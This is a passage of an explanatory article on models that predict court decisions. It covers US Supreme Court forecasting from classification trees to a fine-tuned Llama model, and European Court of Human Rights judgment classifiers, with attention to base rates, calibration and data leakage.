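# Predicting court decisions and judging well

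## What outcome predictors do and what good judging could mean

An outcome predictor is a model that takes information about a court case and predicts the court's decision. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trace the idea to a 1963 paper by Lawlor, who surmised that computers would one day analyse and predict judges' decisions. Their own model predicted the right outcome in 79 percent of the cases they tested. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested a model on two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions, and it predicted 70.2 percent of them correctly.

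Suppose a model correctly predicts the court's decision in four cases out of five. How much this shows about judging depends partly on how researchers arrive at that score and partly on what we mean by good judging.

### The two courts

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court do little besides review other courts' decisions. A few cases start there, usually disputes between states, but the Brennan Center's *How Cases Get to the Supreme Court* counts fewer than 20 of these between 2000 and 2026. In all other cases, a party must ask for review, and four of the nine justices must vote to grant it. According to the federal judiciary's guide, *Supreme Court Procedures*, the justices usually take a case only if it could matter nationally, might settle a conflict between appeals courts, or could set a precedent. The *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tally, *The Statistics* (2025), lists 4,021 petitions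 for the term that began in October 2024, of which the Court granted 68.

When the Court accepts a case, both sides file written arguments, called briefs. Each side's lawyer then gets about half an hour before the justices and spends most of it answering their questions. The justices meet in private and vote. They can affirm the lower court's decision, reverse it, or vacate it, which cancels the decision and usually sends the case back to be reconsidered. One justice in the majority writes the opinion of the Court. A justice who accepts the result but not the reasoning may write a concurring opinion, and one who rejects the result may write a dissent. A tie leaves the lower court's decision standing.

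The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, rules on complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It has 46 judges, one from each member state of the Council of Europe (The Irish Times, 2026). Most complaints come from individuals, who must first have tried every effective domestic remedy. The court decides whether the state violated a particular article. Article 3, for example, prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial, and Article 8 protects private and family life.

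Its judgments follow a fixed layout, which is a large part of their appeal to people who build models. According to Aletras and colleagues, a judgment opens with the procedure, which traces the application's path through the court. The facts come next, covering the applicant's story and the relevant domestic law. A section headed "the law" then sets out the parties' arguments and the court's reasoning, and the operative provisions at the end record whether the court found a violation.

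The Strasbourg court also turns most complaints away. It decided 38,573 applications in 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*, and only about 7,000 of them ended in a judgment. It struck out the rest or declared them inadmissible. So for both courts, a model trained on full decisions learns from a small and unusual selection of disputes. Empirical SCOTUS (2025), a site that compiles statistics on the Supreme Court, warns that most of the Court's decisions are refusals to hear appeals, and that the argued cases in its data do not fully represent that wider activity.

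### Features, labels and scores

Nearly all outcome predictors use supervised learning, in which a computer learns from past examples that include the answer, called the label. The label is usually "reverse" or "affirm" for the Supreme Court and "violation" or "no violation" for the Strasbourg court. Features are the pieces of information the model can use to predict the label.

The label for a case's outcome depends on how someone defines the categories. For the October 2024 Term, *The Statistics* lists 59 cases with full opinions as 31 reversed, 13 vacated and 15 affirmed, and it counts a case that the Court reversed in part and affirmed in part as reversed. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) covers only cases from the federal appeals courts, uses slightly different rules and has no separate column for vacated judgments. It lists 44 reversals and 15 affirmances.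 The reversal rate is about 53 percent under the first scheme and 75 percent under the second, mainly because the second counts vacated judgments as reversals.

Predictors vary more in the features they use. Katz and colleagues took theirs from the Supreme Court Database, in which experts have coded as many as 240 variables for each case. They used the legal issue, the parties, the court the case came from, the identity of the justice casting the vote, the month of argument, and that justice's past rate of voting to reverse, among others. A learning algorithm takes numbers as input, so they turned a variable with 13 possible values, such as the reason for accepting the case, into 13 yes-or-no columns. The final table had a row for each justice's vote in each case and 1,501 columns. Aletras and colleagues used the text of judgments, removing the operative provisions and counting how often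 common sequences of one to four words appeared in the remaining sections.

During training, the algorithm is given the features and the labels, and it adjusts the model's settings so that the outputs match the labels as often as possible. This procedure makes no reference to law, and it would run the same way if the labels recorded which cases newspapers covered.

A flexible enough model could memorise its training cases and be useless on new ones, so researchers test it on cases they kept out of training. Katz and colleagues predicted each term's decisions using a model trained only on earlier terms. Aletras and colleagues split their cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

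The score is the match rate, the share of test cases in which the model's output equals the decision the court reached. The papers call it accuracy. For Strasbourg it comes to:

match rate = (violations the model named correctly + non-violations it named correctly) ÷ all test cases

### Why 70 percent can mean nothing

Suppose the Supreme Court reversed 70 of 100 cases and affirmed 30. Someone who guessed "reverse" every time without reading any of them would score 70 percent. This is the base rate, or how often the most common outcome occurs. A model that scores 80 percent gets only ten more cases right than that person, but it makes 20 errors instead of 30.

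The total also doesn't show which outcomes a model predicts well. A model could score 80 by correctly predicting all 70 reversals and 10 of the 30 affirmances, or by correctly predicting 62 reversals and 18 affirmances. A lawyer who wants to know whether a client's win below is likely to survive would much prefer the second model. A model can even be informative when it scores below the base rate. Suppose a model correctly predicts 49 reversals and 20 affirmances, for a match rate of 69 percent, one point lower than always guessing "reverse." It predicts "affirm" 41 times and is right 20 times, so the cases it picks have an almost 50 percent chance of affirmance, compared with 30 percent for all cases. Always guessing "reverse" doesn't distinguish between cases at all.

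The invented numbers are close to the real ones. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2025-2026* lists 891 reversals in 1,250 decisions since 2007, or 71 percent. One plausible explanation for the high rate is that justices choose their own cases and have less reason to review rulings they agree with.

The reversal rate changes over time, though. Katz and colleagues put it at 63 percent over the 35 terms before their study, but across the whole period from 1816 to 2015 they counted 16,718 affirmances and 11,291 reversals. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right about 40 percent of the time over that whole period, so always guessing "affirm" would have been better. More recently, Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reported that the justices found fault with the appeals courts less often in the October 2025 Term than in the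 terms just before it. But one term is weak evidence of a trend, and the justices heard only 59 cases in that one, according to Bomboy (2026) in *The Supreme Court in Review*.

In Strasbourg the base rate is higher still. The court delivered 914 judgments in 2025 and found at least one violation in 816 of them, so a person who predicted "violation" every time would have been right 89 percent of the time. The 79 percent accuracy that Aletras and colleagues reported shouldn't be judged against that figure. They selected equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases for each article, which lowered the base rate in their data to 50 percent, and their labels record whether a particular article was violated, not whether any was.

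### What judging well could mean

Most obviously, we want a judge to reach the legally correct result. If the law, properly applied to the facts, favours the applicant, then the applicant should win. This assumes that at least some cases have better and worse answers, which we take for granted here. The assumption is much weaker than legal formalism, which Aletras and colleagues describe as the view that the law is rationally determinate and judges decide by applying rules to facts. Someone can reject formalism, and think that many of the disputes that reach a supreme court have no single right answer, while still believing that some judgments are mistakes.

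A list of outcomes records which result the court reached. To record whether each result was correct, somebody would have to apply a legal standard to each case. The share of answers that are right by that standard (the correctness rate) is a different quantity from the match rate. People would disagree about which results were correct. *The Statistics* shows at least one justice dissenting, at least in part, in 33 of the 58 cases that the Supreme Court decided with full opinions in the October 2024 Term. Eight of the 58 split five to four. In a case like that, the recorded outcome would have changed if one justice in the majority had voted the other way, even with the same facts, statute and arguments.

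People also expect a judge to give sound reasons. A judge who misreads a statute can still reach the right result, but the misreading may well do harm in a later case when other courts follow it. An outcome label does not record those reasons. In six of those 58 cases, no justice dissented, but at least one agreed with the result without fully joining the Court's reasoning. An outcome predictor receives the same label for those six as it would if all nine justices had agreed on the reasoning. The Oklahoma charter-school case of May 2025 ended in a four-to-four tie. Truscott and Feldman record a 22-word opinion that did not disclose how anyone voted, and the label is "affirmed", as it would be if the Court had explained its decision at length.

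Courts sometimes give no reasons for their decisions. In *Closing the Book on OT2025*, Vladeck (2026) counted 133 rulings by the full Supreme Court on emergency applications in the October 2025 Term. He objected to a late one, in a case about deporting people to third countries, because the Court did not explain it. Aletras and colleagues note that single judges at the European Court of Human Rights disposed of about 78,700 applications in 2015 under rules that did not require them to give reasons. Yet the same court expects national courts to make their reasons available. legalblog.ie's *Civil Decision [ECHR]*, a digest of its case law on fair trials, includes *Ryakib Biryukov v. Russia* (2008), in which the problem was that the public had no access to the reasons a claim had failed. On that view, a court owes the public its reasons as well as a correct result.

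Good judging could also mean consistency. A consistent judge treats like cases alike and ignores facts that ought not to matter, such as an applicant's nationality in a complaint about prison conditions. Outcome data can help most here. A researcher could look for pairs of applicants with the same complaint and the same conditions of detention, and ask why one won and the other lost. But somebody first has to decide which facts make two cases alike, and the data have to include those facts. Consistency is also not enough for good judging, since a court that rejected every applicant would be perfectly consistent.

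Outcome predictors can also use any feature that improves their match rate, including facts that should not influence a judge. Katz and colleagues gave their model the time since oral argument, because the Supreme Court's quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. Aletras and colleagues found that text from the procedure section of Strasbourg judgments, which contains details such as the applicant's name and country of origin, was enough by itself to predict outcomes better than chance. It is sensible for a forecaster to use these facts. But a judge who ruled against someone because her case had taken a long time, or because of where she was born, would be judging badly, even if most of the judge's colleagues would have ruled the same way.

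Last, a court should hear the parties fairly. Each side should have the chance to present its case and answer the other's before someone who has not already decided. Briefs and oral argument exist largely for this purpose, but the Supreme Court can reverse a lower court summarily, in an unsigned opinion, without full briefing or oral argument. Vladeck, in *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, counted eight such rulings partway through the October 2025 Term, after two in the whole previous term and none in the one before that. A list of outcomes doesn't distinguish those eight from reversals that followed full briefing and argument. The parties who lost that way could reasonably complain about how the Court treated them, even if a full hearing would have led to the same result.

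## How models forecast the US Supreme Court

Forecasting a court means predicting a decision from information available before the court made it. The Supreme Court suits forecasting because it starts a new set of cases each October and decides them months later. Over more than twenty years, the main published models have predicted between 70 and 82 percent of cases correctly. But in recent terms, always guessing "reverse" would often have scored above 70 percent too, so the value of each result depends on how the researchers ran the test.

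### Trees against experts

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) reports the result of a contest between a simple algorithm and legal experts to forecast the Court's decisions in its October 2002 Term. The algorithm used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party asking for review, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the party asking for review had made a constitutional claim. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes the contest as background to a newer model.

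The algorithm used these facts to build classification trees, which are chains of questions that end in a prediction. It starts with a set of past votes and finds the question whose answer best separates votes to reverse from votes to affirm. For a conservative justice, that might be whether the lower court's decision was liberal. It then finds the best follow-up question for each of the two groups, and continues until further questions stop helping. A new case follows the branches that match its facts, and the tree predicts whichever vote was more common among the past cases that followed the same branches. Ruger and colleagues also used the predicted votes of some justices as inputs when predicting others.

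The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Each forecast only cases in their own field, before oral argument, so they had roughly the same information as the algorithm. The algorithm got 75 percent of the cases right. The experts' individual forecasts were right 59 percent of the time, and when Ruger and colleagues pooled the experts' votes on each case, the pooled forecasts were right 66 percent of the time.

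At predicting the votes of individual justices, however, the two sides were about equal, at 67 or 68 percent. Accuracy on votes can differ from accuracy on cases because a majority decides each case. If the Court reverses by five to four, a forecaster who wrongly expects one member of the majority to affirm gets the case wrong despite predicting the other eight votes correctly. Another forecaster could get only five votes right in a unanimous reversal and still get the case right. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) makes the same point about forecasts from oral argument, which can identify most of the votes in a case and still miss the winner if the errors include the pivotal justices.

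The contest covered a single term. Katz and colleagues pointed out that the trees worked only for the nine justices who had served together since 1994, so nobody could test them on earlier Courts or on the Court after 2005, when its membership began to change.

### A forest that grows with the Court

Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would keep working regardless of who sat on the Court. They used a random forest, a large collection of classification trees. A single tree tends to learn chance patterns in its training data, such as a run of unusual tax cases. Training each tree on a different random sample makes these patterns vary between trees, so their effects partly cancel out when the forest averages the trees' predictions.

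To forecast the 1950 term, for example, the procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers give the algorithm every justice's vote from the terms before 1950 and withhold everything from 1950 onwards.
2. The algorithm draws a random sample of those past votes and grows a tree on it, considering only a random subset of the features as it does so. It repeats this until it has five new trees.
3. The five new trees join the forest left over from the previous term. The forest started in 1816 with 125 trees, five for each term since 1791.
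4. If a justice has joined or left the Court, the researchers grow a fresh forest instead of adding to the old one.
5. The forest averages its trees' predictions for each justice's vote in each 1950 case. If most of the justices come out as votes to reverse, the forecast for the case is "reverse".
6. When the term is over, its votes join the training data for 1951.

Katz and colleagues also tried building a new forest every term. They preferred the growing forest because it runs much faster and gives steadier predictions, since most of its trees stay the same from year to year. Within a term, the only feature that changes is the time since oral argument in an undecided case.

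Katz and colleagues compared the forest with three simple rules, which they call null models. The first always guesses "reverse". The second guesses the most common outcome in the Court's history up to that point, which even in recent decades would have meant guessing "affirm" every time. The third, which is the hardest to beat, guesses the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. They chose ten because it was close to the best possible window for the full two centuries. A forecaster could have known that only in hindsight, so they were deliberately giving this rule an advantage.

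The ten-term rule correctly predicted 67.5 percent of cases and 66.2 percent of votes, while the forest correctly predicted 70.2 percent of cases and 71.9 percent of votes. The 2.7-point gap on cases amounts to roughly 760 more correct forecasts across 28,000 decisions and is unlikely to be due to luck.

The forest's advantage was uneven, though. It struggled against the ten-term rule in its first decades and beat it consistently only after the Civil War. In the most recent period, under Chief Justice Roberts, its performance dipped against both that rule and always guessing "reverse". Across the two centuries, it correctly predicted 83 percent of the cases that the Court left alone but only half of those it reversed. The headline figure therefore overstates how much a lawyer with a case before the Court in 2015 could rely on the forest.

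### Questions from the bench and a crowd of players

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, added details of oral argument to their model's inputs. They used boosting, which also combines many trees but grows them one after another, training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their model predicted 74 percent of cases correctly for 2005 to 2015.

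That number is higher than the forest's 70 percent, but the tests were different. Kaufman and colleagues split their cases at random into training and test sets, so a model forecasting a case from the 2012 term could have trained on other cases from that term, including some that the Court decided later. Stiglitz warns that cases within a term share influences, such as the public mood, relations among the justices, and how the administration is treating the Court. A random split lets some information about these influences into the training data. This is a mild form of leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model through its inputs or training data and inflates its score.

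In 2009 Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers behind the forest, started FantasySCOTUS, a free online league whose players predict case outcomes and each justice's vote. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, drew on more than 600,000 of these predictions from over 7,000 participants. The crowd's combined predictions were right in 81 percent of cases in the October 2021 Term, 75 percent in the 2022 Term and 83 percent in the 2023 Term, according to Blackman's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS* on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog. Accuracy fell to 76 percent in the October 2024 Term, according to his *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) on the same blog.

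In three of these four terms, the crowd scored above the 75 percent that Ruger and colleagues' algorithm reached in the October 2002 Term, but the players have an advantage. They can enter a prediction at any time until the Court releases its decision, so they can read commentary on the argument, see related rulings and notice how long a case is taking. The winner in the October 2024 Term earned 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, or 484 of 495 votes at ten points a vote. Because players can predict so late, this score doesn't show how accurate a skilled lawyer could be on the day of argument.

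Blackman has since lost interest in his own algorithm, which he says was about 70 percent accurate at its peak around 2016. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he explains that coding each case took too long, and says an AI agent would now forecast a case far more accurately with much less work, though he gives no figures to support this. He also thinks the Court has become more predictable with its newer members. He and his co-authors had earlier found the Roberts Court less predictable than its immediate predecessors, but their data ended in 2015. The Court's membership has changed a good deal since then, so both could be true.

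### A language model trained on votes

The most detailed recent test is Stiglitz's, from April 2026. His system starts from the documents in a case (the lower court's decision, the briefs from the parties and outside groups, and the transcript of oral argument) rather than from a database that takes a team months to code. The test covers about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes, from the October 2010 term, when Justice Kagan joined, through the October 2024 term. Older cases would have added data, but they are less useful for predicting how the present justices will behave.

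The documents are too long and contain too much irrelevant material, so Stiglitz first condenses them. He prompts large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to extract the points most likely to affect the decision. These include the legal questions and how courts and agencies would be affected if the justices adopted one rule over another. He also takes from the transcript how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were, and who interrupted whom. He puts the results in a structured file for each case.

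Stiglitz then fine-tunes a language model on these files, which means he takes a model already trained on a huge body of general text and trains it further on a narrow task. He uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion adjustable numbers and is available for others to modify. His method leaves those numbers unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, which takes three to four hours on a single specialised chip. For each justice in each case, the model outputs a probability that the justice will vote to reverse.

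He trained the model on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it only on the October 2024 Term. This avoids the problem with shuffled cases, because nothing from the test term is in the training set. He also left out news commentary and how long the Court took to decide, both of which FantasySCOTUS players can use. Somebody could therefore have made the same forecast as soon as oral argument ended.

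Stiglitz uses a simulation to turn the nine justices' probabilities of voting to reverse into a forecast for the case. In each of 10,000 trials, a computer draws a vote for every justice according to that justice's probability, so a justice at 70 percent votes to reverse in about seven trials out of ten. The model's probability of reversal is the share of trials in which a majority votes to reverse. Simply counting the justices above 50 percent would treat a justice at 51 percent the same as one at 99.

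The simulation also has to account for justices' tendency to move together. Suppose each of the nine has a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse. If they voted independently, the Court would reverse about 73 percent of the time, because a few unexpected votes on one side would usually be offset by others. If they always voted as a bloc, it would reverse only 60 percent of the time. Stiglitz models something in between by adding a random push to each trial that shifts all nine votes in the same direction. He set the strength of this push using separate data.

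The model correctly predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of case outcomes. The older methods were rerun on the same term, so their results can be compared directly with the model's.

| Forecaster, October 2024 Term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Classification trees, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, retrained | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
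| Fine-tuned language model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | about 80% | 76% |

None of the older algorithms did meaningfully better on cases than always guessing "reverse." The random forest loses its two-point lead without information that only became available after the argument. Stiglitz had to simplify the classification trees to rerun them, so the comparison may be a little unfair to Ruger and colleagues. Still, the table suggests that a match rate in the low or middle 70s was almost no help in forecasting who would win that term.

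### What 82 percent is worth

In the test term, the Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases and affirmed in 15, so always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 41 cases. Based on the detailed scores Stiglitz reports, the language model correctly predicted 39 of the reversals and 7 of the affirmances. That makes 46 correct predictions, five more than always guessing "reverse".

Fifty-six cases is a small sample. The usual 95 percent margin of error on a score of 46 out of 56 runs from about 70 to 90 percent, which includes the 73 percent that always guessing "reverse" would have scored. Comparing the two forecasts case by case gives slightly stronger evidence, because they covered the same cases and differed only on the nine where the model predicted "affirm". The model was right on seven of those. Someone who tossed a coin for each would get seven or more right about 9 percent of the time.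 So the model probably has some ability to tell which cases the Court will affirm, but one term is too little data to establish that.

The result for individual votes is firmer. The model got about 371 of 501 votes right, while always guessing "reverse" would have got 328 right. This is still weaker evidence than 501 independent votes would give, because the nine votes in a case often go the same way for the same reason.

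Stiglitz emphasises that the model beat the human crowd at predicting case outcomes, 82 percent to 76. The gap was about four cases, and the crowd had scored 83 percent the term before. The crowd was also clearly better at predicting justices' votes. Given that the players had more information and more time, the model now seems to be in the same range as a good human crowd. None of the older algorithms in the table reached that range on votes.

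The model often missed affirmances, getting eight of the term's fifteen wrong. It correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances and neither of the two that split five to four. One of the unanimous decisions it missed was the January 2025 ruling on the federal TikTok law. Stiglitz's explanation is that the model predicts reversal when little in a case points either way, because the Court usually reverses. This is a sensible way to maximise a match rate, though it leads to these misses.

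### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A forecast of "reverse, with 60 percent probability" is more informative than a forecast of "reverse" if the model is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 60 percent probability occur about 60 percent of the time. Earlier work on the Court reported only how many forecasts were right, and Stiglitz says he knows of no previous study of justices' votes that measured calibration.

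He uses two measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = average of (probability of reversal − result)², where the result is 1 for "reverse" and 0 for "affirm"

If the model gives a justice an 80 percent chance of reversing and the justice does reverse, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.2, and the score for that vote is the gap squared, or 0.04. If the justice affirms, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. The model scored 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases.

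Stiglitz compares the model's score of 0.17 with the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by predicting "reverse" with certainty every time. That is a weak baseline, because no sensible forecaster would be certain. A forecaster who knew only that about 65 percent of votes are to reverse, and so said "65 percent" every time, would score about 0.23. The equivalent score for cases is about 0.20. The model beats both, but by less than the comparison with 0.35 implies.

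The other measure, expected calibration error, reflects only calibration. Stiglitz sorted the votes into ten groups by predicted probability, such as 60 to 70 percent, and compared the predicted probability in each group with the actual share of votes to reverse. The average gap, weighted by group size, was 0.058, or about six percentage points. He considers this good compared with similar models. For case outcomes, he had enough data for only three groups, and the error was 0.09.

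Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who said "65 percent" about every vote would be almost perfectly calibrated, but would tell a lawyer nothing about any particular justice. The Brier score accounts for this because it also improves when forecasts move correctly towards 0 or 100 percent.

Stiglitz reports that the model was right in every case where its confidence was at least 75 percent, and he presents this as a sign that its confidence can be relied on. But a well-calibrated model should be wrong in about one in five of the cases it predicts with 80 percent confidence. Either the model's confidence in those cases was too low or it did well by chance that term, and it would take several more terms to find out which.

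### Taking away oral argument

Stiglitz ran an ablation study to find out how much the model depended on oral argument. This involved removing everything drawn from the transcripts, training a second version on what was left, and testing it on the same term. The match rate fell from 74 to 70 percent on votes and from 82 to 71 percent on cases.

The version without argument, which had the lower court's decision and all the briefs but no transcript, got 40 of the 56 cases right, one fewer than always guessing "reverse". It predicted only 3 of the 15 affirmances. It got 70 percent of the justices' votes right, against a base rate of 65 percent, so it had learned something about the justices, but not enough to forecast winners better than always guessing "reverse". The gap between the two versions is only six cases, so the same caution about small samples applies.

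Adding the argument transcripts raised the match rate by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch. It made little difference for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh, and in a few instances lowered the rate slightly. Without the transcripts, Gorsuch was the hardest to predict, with a match rate of about 55 percent. Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's approach to the law may be too complicated to capture with the basic facts of a case, and that Sotomayor and Jackson may show more of what they think when they ask questions.

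Chief Justice Roberts once looked at 28 cases and found that the side that received more questions lost 86 percent of the time. Unlike Stiglitz, he didn't compare this with a forecast from the briefs, so his result doesn't show how much the questions add to what a well-informed observer would already expect.

A justice's questions at oral argument can be excellent evidence of her vote even if nothing the lawyers say affects it. She might have decided weeks earlier and put hostile questions to the side she plans to vote against. The link between questions and votes therefore does not show that oral argument changes anyone's mind. Whether argument changes votes matters a great deal to a lawyer preparing to argue but is irrelevant to a forecaster.

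### Asking a general-purpose model

Most lawyers will describe a case to a commercial chatbot and ask who will win, rather than fine-tune a model. Haim and colleagues tested this approach in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026). According to Stiglitz, the models they prompted predicted between 76 and 82 percent of cases correctly in the October 2023 Term. Their best result was slightly below the human crowd's 83 percent for the same term, but without any special training it was about equal to what Stiglitz's own model achieved a term later.

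In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case of the October 2025 Term. They found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual scores overstated their ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological line-up rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases, which the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds.

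A forecaster who knows only which party's president appointed each justice could score well while misunderstanding a case. The present Court has six justices appointed by Republican presidents and three appointed by Democrats. Suppose the forecaster predicts, in a case about presidential power, that the six will vote to reverse and the three to affirm, but the Court reverses unanimously because the lower court had no jurisdiction. The forecaster gets the outcome and six of the nine votes (67 percent) right, despite being wrong about the issue that decided the case and about whether the justices would divide.

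Such cases are common. In the October 2024 Term, according to Stiglitz's breakdown, 23 cases were unanimous and only nine split six to three. His model got 89 percent of the six-to-three cases right, and its best month was June, when many of the most politically charged decisions come out. Knowing the usual alliances is part of forecasting, and human experts use that knowledge too. But a lawyer who wants to know whether a particular argument will work needs more than that, and a model's accuracy on votes doesn't distinguish knowledge of alliances from knowledge of which arguments will work.

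A better test would measure how much a model improves on a forecaster who knows only the base rate and the justices' usual alliances. It would also include separate results for cases in which those alliances didn't hold. Stillwell and Harrington's results come from models released in 2025, so they don't establish how well later models would do. The metrics would have the same problem even with a much stronger model.

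### When the decision is already in the training text

Language models are harder to test on past cases than the random forest was. The forest's only information about the Court was a table of votes from earlier terms. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, which can include the Court's opinions, news reports about them and law firms' summaries for clients. If a researcher in 2026 asks a model to "forecast" a case that the Court decided in 2023, the outcome may well be in the model's training text.

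Memory of a case could inflate a model's score even if the model can't reproduce the opinion. A weak association between the names of the parties and the word "reversed" could shift the prediction. Removing the outcome from the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the information is stored in the model. Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve it either, since the researcher has no easy way to check that the instruction worked. Researchers can partly check for memory by giving the model only the name of each case. If it still predicts the outcomes well above the base rate, memory is a likely explanation.

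The safest approach is to compare when a model was trained or released with when the cases were decided. The October 2023 Term was over by early July 2024, so in a test like that of Haim and colleagues, a model trained on later text could have an unfair advantage. Stillwell and Harrington's test has much less of this problem because the companies had released all four models before the October 2025 Term began. Those models could have had access to the outcomes only through later material, such as a live web search.

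Stiglitz's Llama model also could not have learned the decisions of the October 2024 Term in its original training, because the paper that introduced the Llama 3 models dates from July 2024, before the term opened. However, Stiglitz used other, unnamed language models to extract the key points from the briefs and transcripts. If their training text included the decisions, their descriptions of what was at stake could have leaned towards the arguments that eventually won. Nothing in his results indicates that this happened, but he could rule it out by repeating the extraction with a model that predates the term.

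Publishing a forecast before the Court rules avoids the problem. After oral argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police obtaining phone-location records from everyone near a crime, National Law Review published the results of an experiment with three commercial legal products. All three forecast that the Court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie, two by five to four and one by seven to two. The Associated Press thought after the argument that the justices were inclined to allow the searches. Feldman recounts that the Court held by six to three that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so all three products predicted the general direction correctly but not the vote count.

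The Economist has a similar project, SCOTUSbot, which asks language models about prominent cases. For the October 2025 Term, it invited the public to compete against them in Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* gave the bot's forecast that the president would lose eight to one in his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. He did lose, but The Washington Post had described his chances as extremely low before the argument, so this forecast is little evidence of whether the bot can do better than an attentive newspaper reader.

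To measure that, a forecaster would have to publish a prediction for every case in a term before the Court decides it. Stiglitz has been posting live forecasts for the October 2025 Term in a public research log. A second full term would roughly double the number of cases available for judging his model, and would test whether the patterns it learned from the justices' earlier votes still hold.

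## How models classify judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

Stiglitz could forecast pending Supreme Court cases because the briefs and transcripts are public before the justices rule. The European Court of Human Rights publishes much less before it decides, so most researchers have trained and tested their models on its finished judgments. These models have often matched the court's decisions in 75 to 90 percent of test cases, compared with mostly 60 to 70 percent for models that use documents from before the decision.

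### From word counts to a verdict

Aletras and colleagues collected judgments in English under Articles 3, 6 and 8. For each article they kept every case with the rarer outcome and drew an equal number at random from the rest. This gave them 584 cases: 250 under Article 3, 80 under Article 6 and 254 under Article 8. The Court had found a violation in half of them.

The model used two descriptions of each judgment. The first counted how often each of the 2,000 most common short word sequences appeared. The second used 30 topics, which are groups of sequences that tend to appear in the same judgments. Topics let a model treat different phrases as evidence of the same thing. They also replace 2,000 numbers with 30, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a small set of cases.

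The learning algorithm was a support vector machine. It treats each judgment as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, and fits a flat boundary between violations and non-violations. If several boundaries would work, it uses the one with the widest gap to the nearest cases. Real cases rarely separate perfectly, so the researchers also choose how heavily to penalise cases on the wrong side.

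The result is a weight for each feature. Positive weights count towards "violation" and negative weights towards "no violation". Suppose a model for Article 3 used only three phrases, with these invented weights:

score = 0.6 × (mentions of "police custody") + 0.3 × (mentions of "medical report") − 0.8 × (mentions of "life sentence") − 0.5

The model outputs "violation" if the score is above zero. A judgment that mentions police custody four times and a medical report twice, but never a life sentence, scores 2.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the output is "violation". A judgment that mentions police custody once, a medical report once and a life sentence three times scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 2.4 − 0.5 = −2.0, so the output is "no violation". The model has no access to what the sentences mean, so "The applicant was never in police custody" adds 0.6 to the score, just as "the applicant was beaten in police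 custody" does.

This method is crude, but the weights in the real model often fit the court's case law. A topic about long prison sentences counted against a violation of Article 3, and a topic about states failing to enforce their own courts' judgments counted towards a violation of Article 6. Other correct outputs had little to do with the right in question. In *Buldan v. Turkey*, for example, the applicant complained mainly about a death, under Article 2, which protects the right to life. In such cases the court concentrates on Article 2 and rarely considers Article 3 separately, so the label for Article 3 is "no violation". The model predicted this label correctly, but the label is little evidence of whether anyone suffered inhuman treatment.

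The most predictive single section was the "circumstances of the case", which describes what happened to the applicant and in the national courts. Combining it with the topics gave the average accuracy of 79 percent that made the study well known.

| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances of the case | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
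| Both together | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

Predictions based on the law section were the least accurate, at 62 percent. Aletras and colleagues cautiously suggested that judges may respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules, a view known as legal realism. One reason for caution is that their data had no law section for 360 of the 584 cases, and a model with no text for most of its cases will do badly however much the law matters to judges. They explain that the court leaves the section out when it finds a complaint inadmissible, which they counted as a non-violation. But only 292 of the cases were non-violations, so at least 68 violation cases must have lacked the section too, perhaps because the software failed to find it.

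### Facts written after the decision

The court writes the circumstances section as part of the judgment, when the judges already know who has won. They also decide which events are relevant enough to include and how much space to give them.

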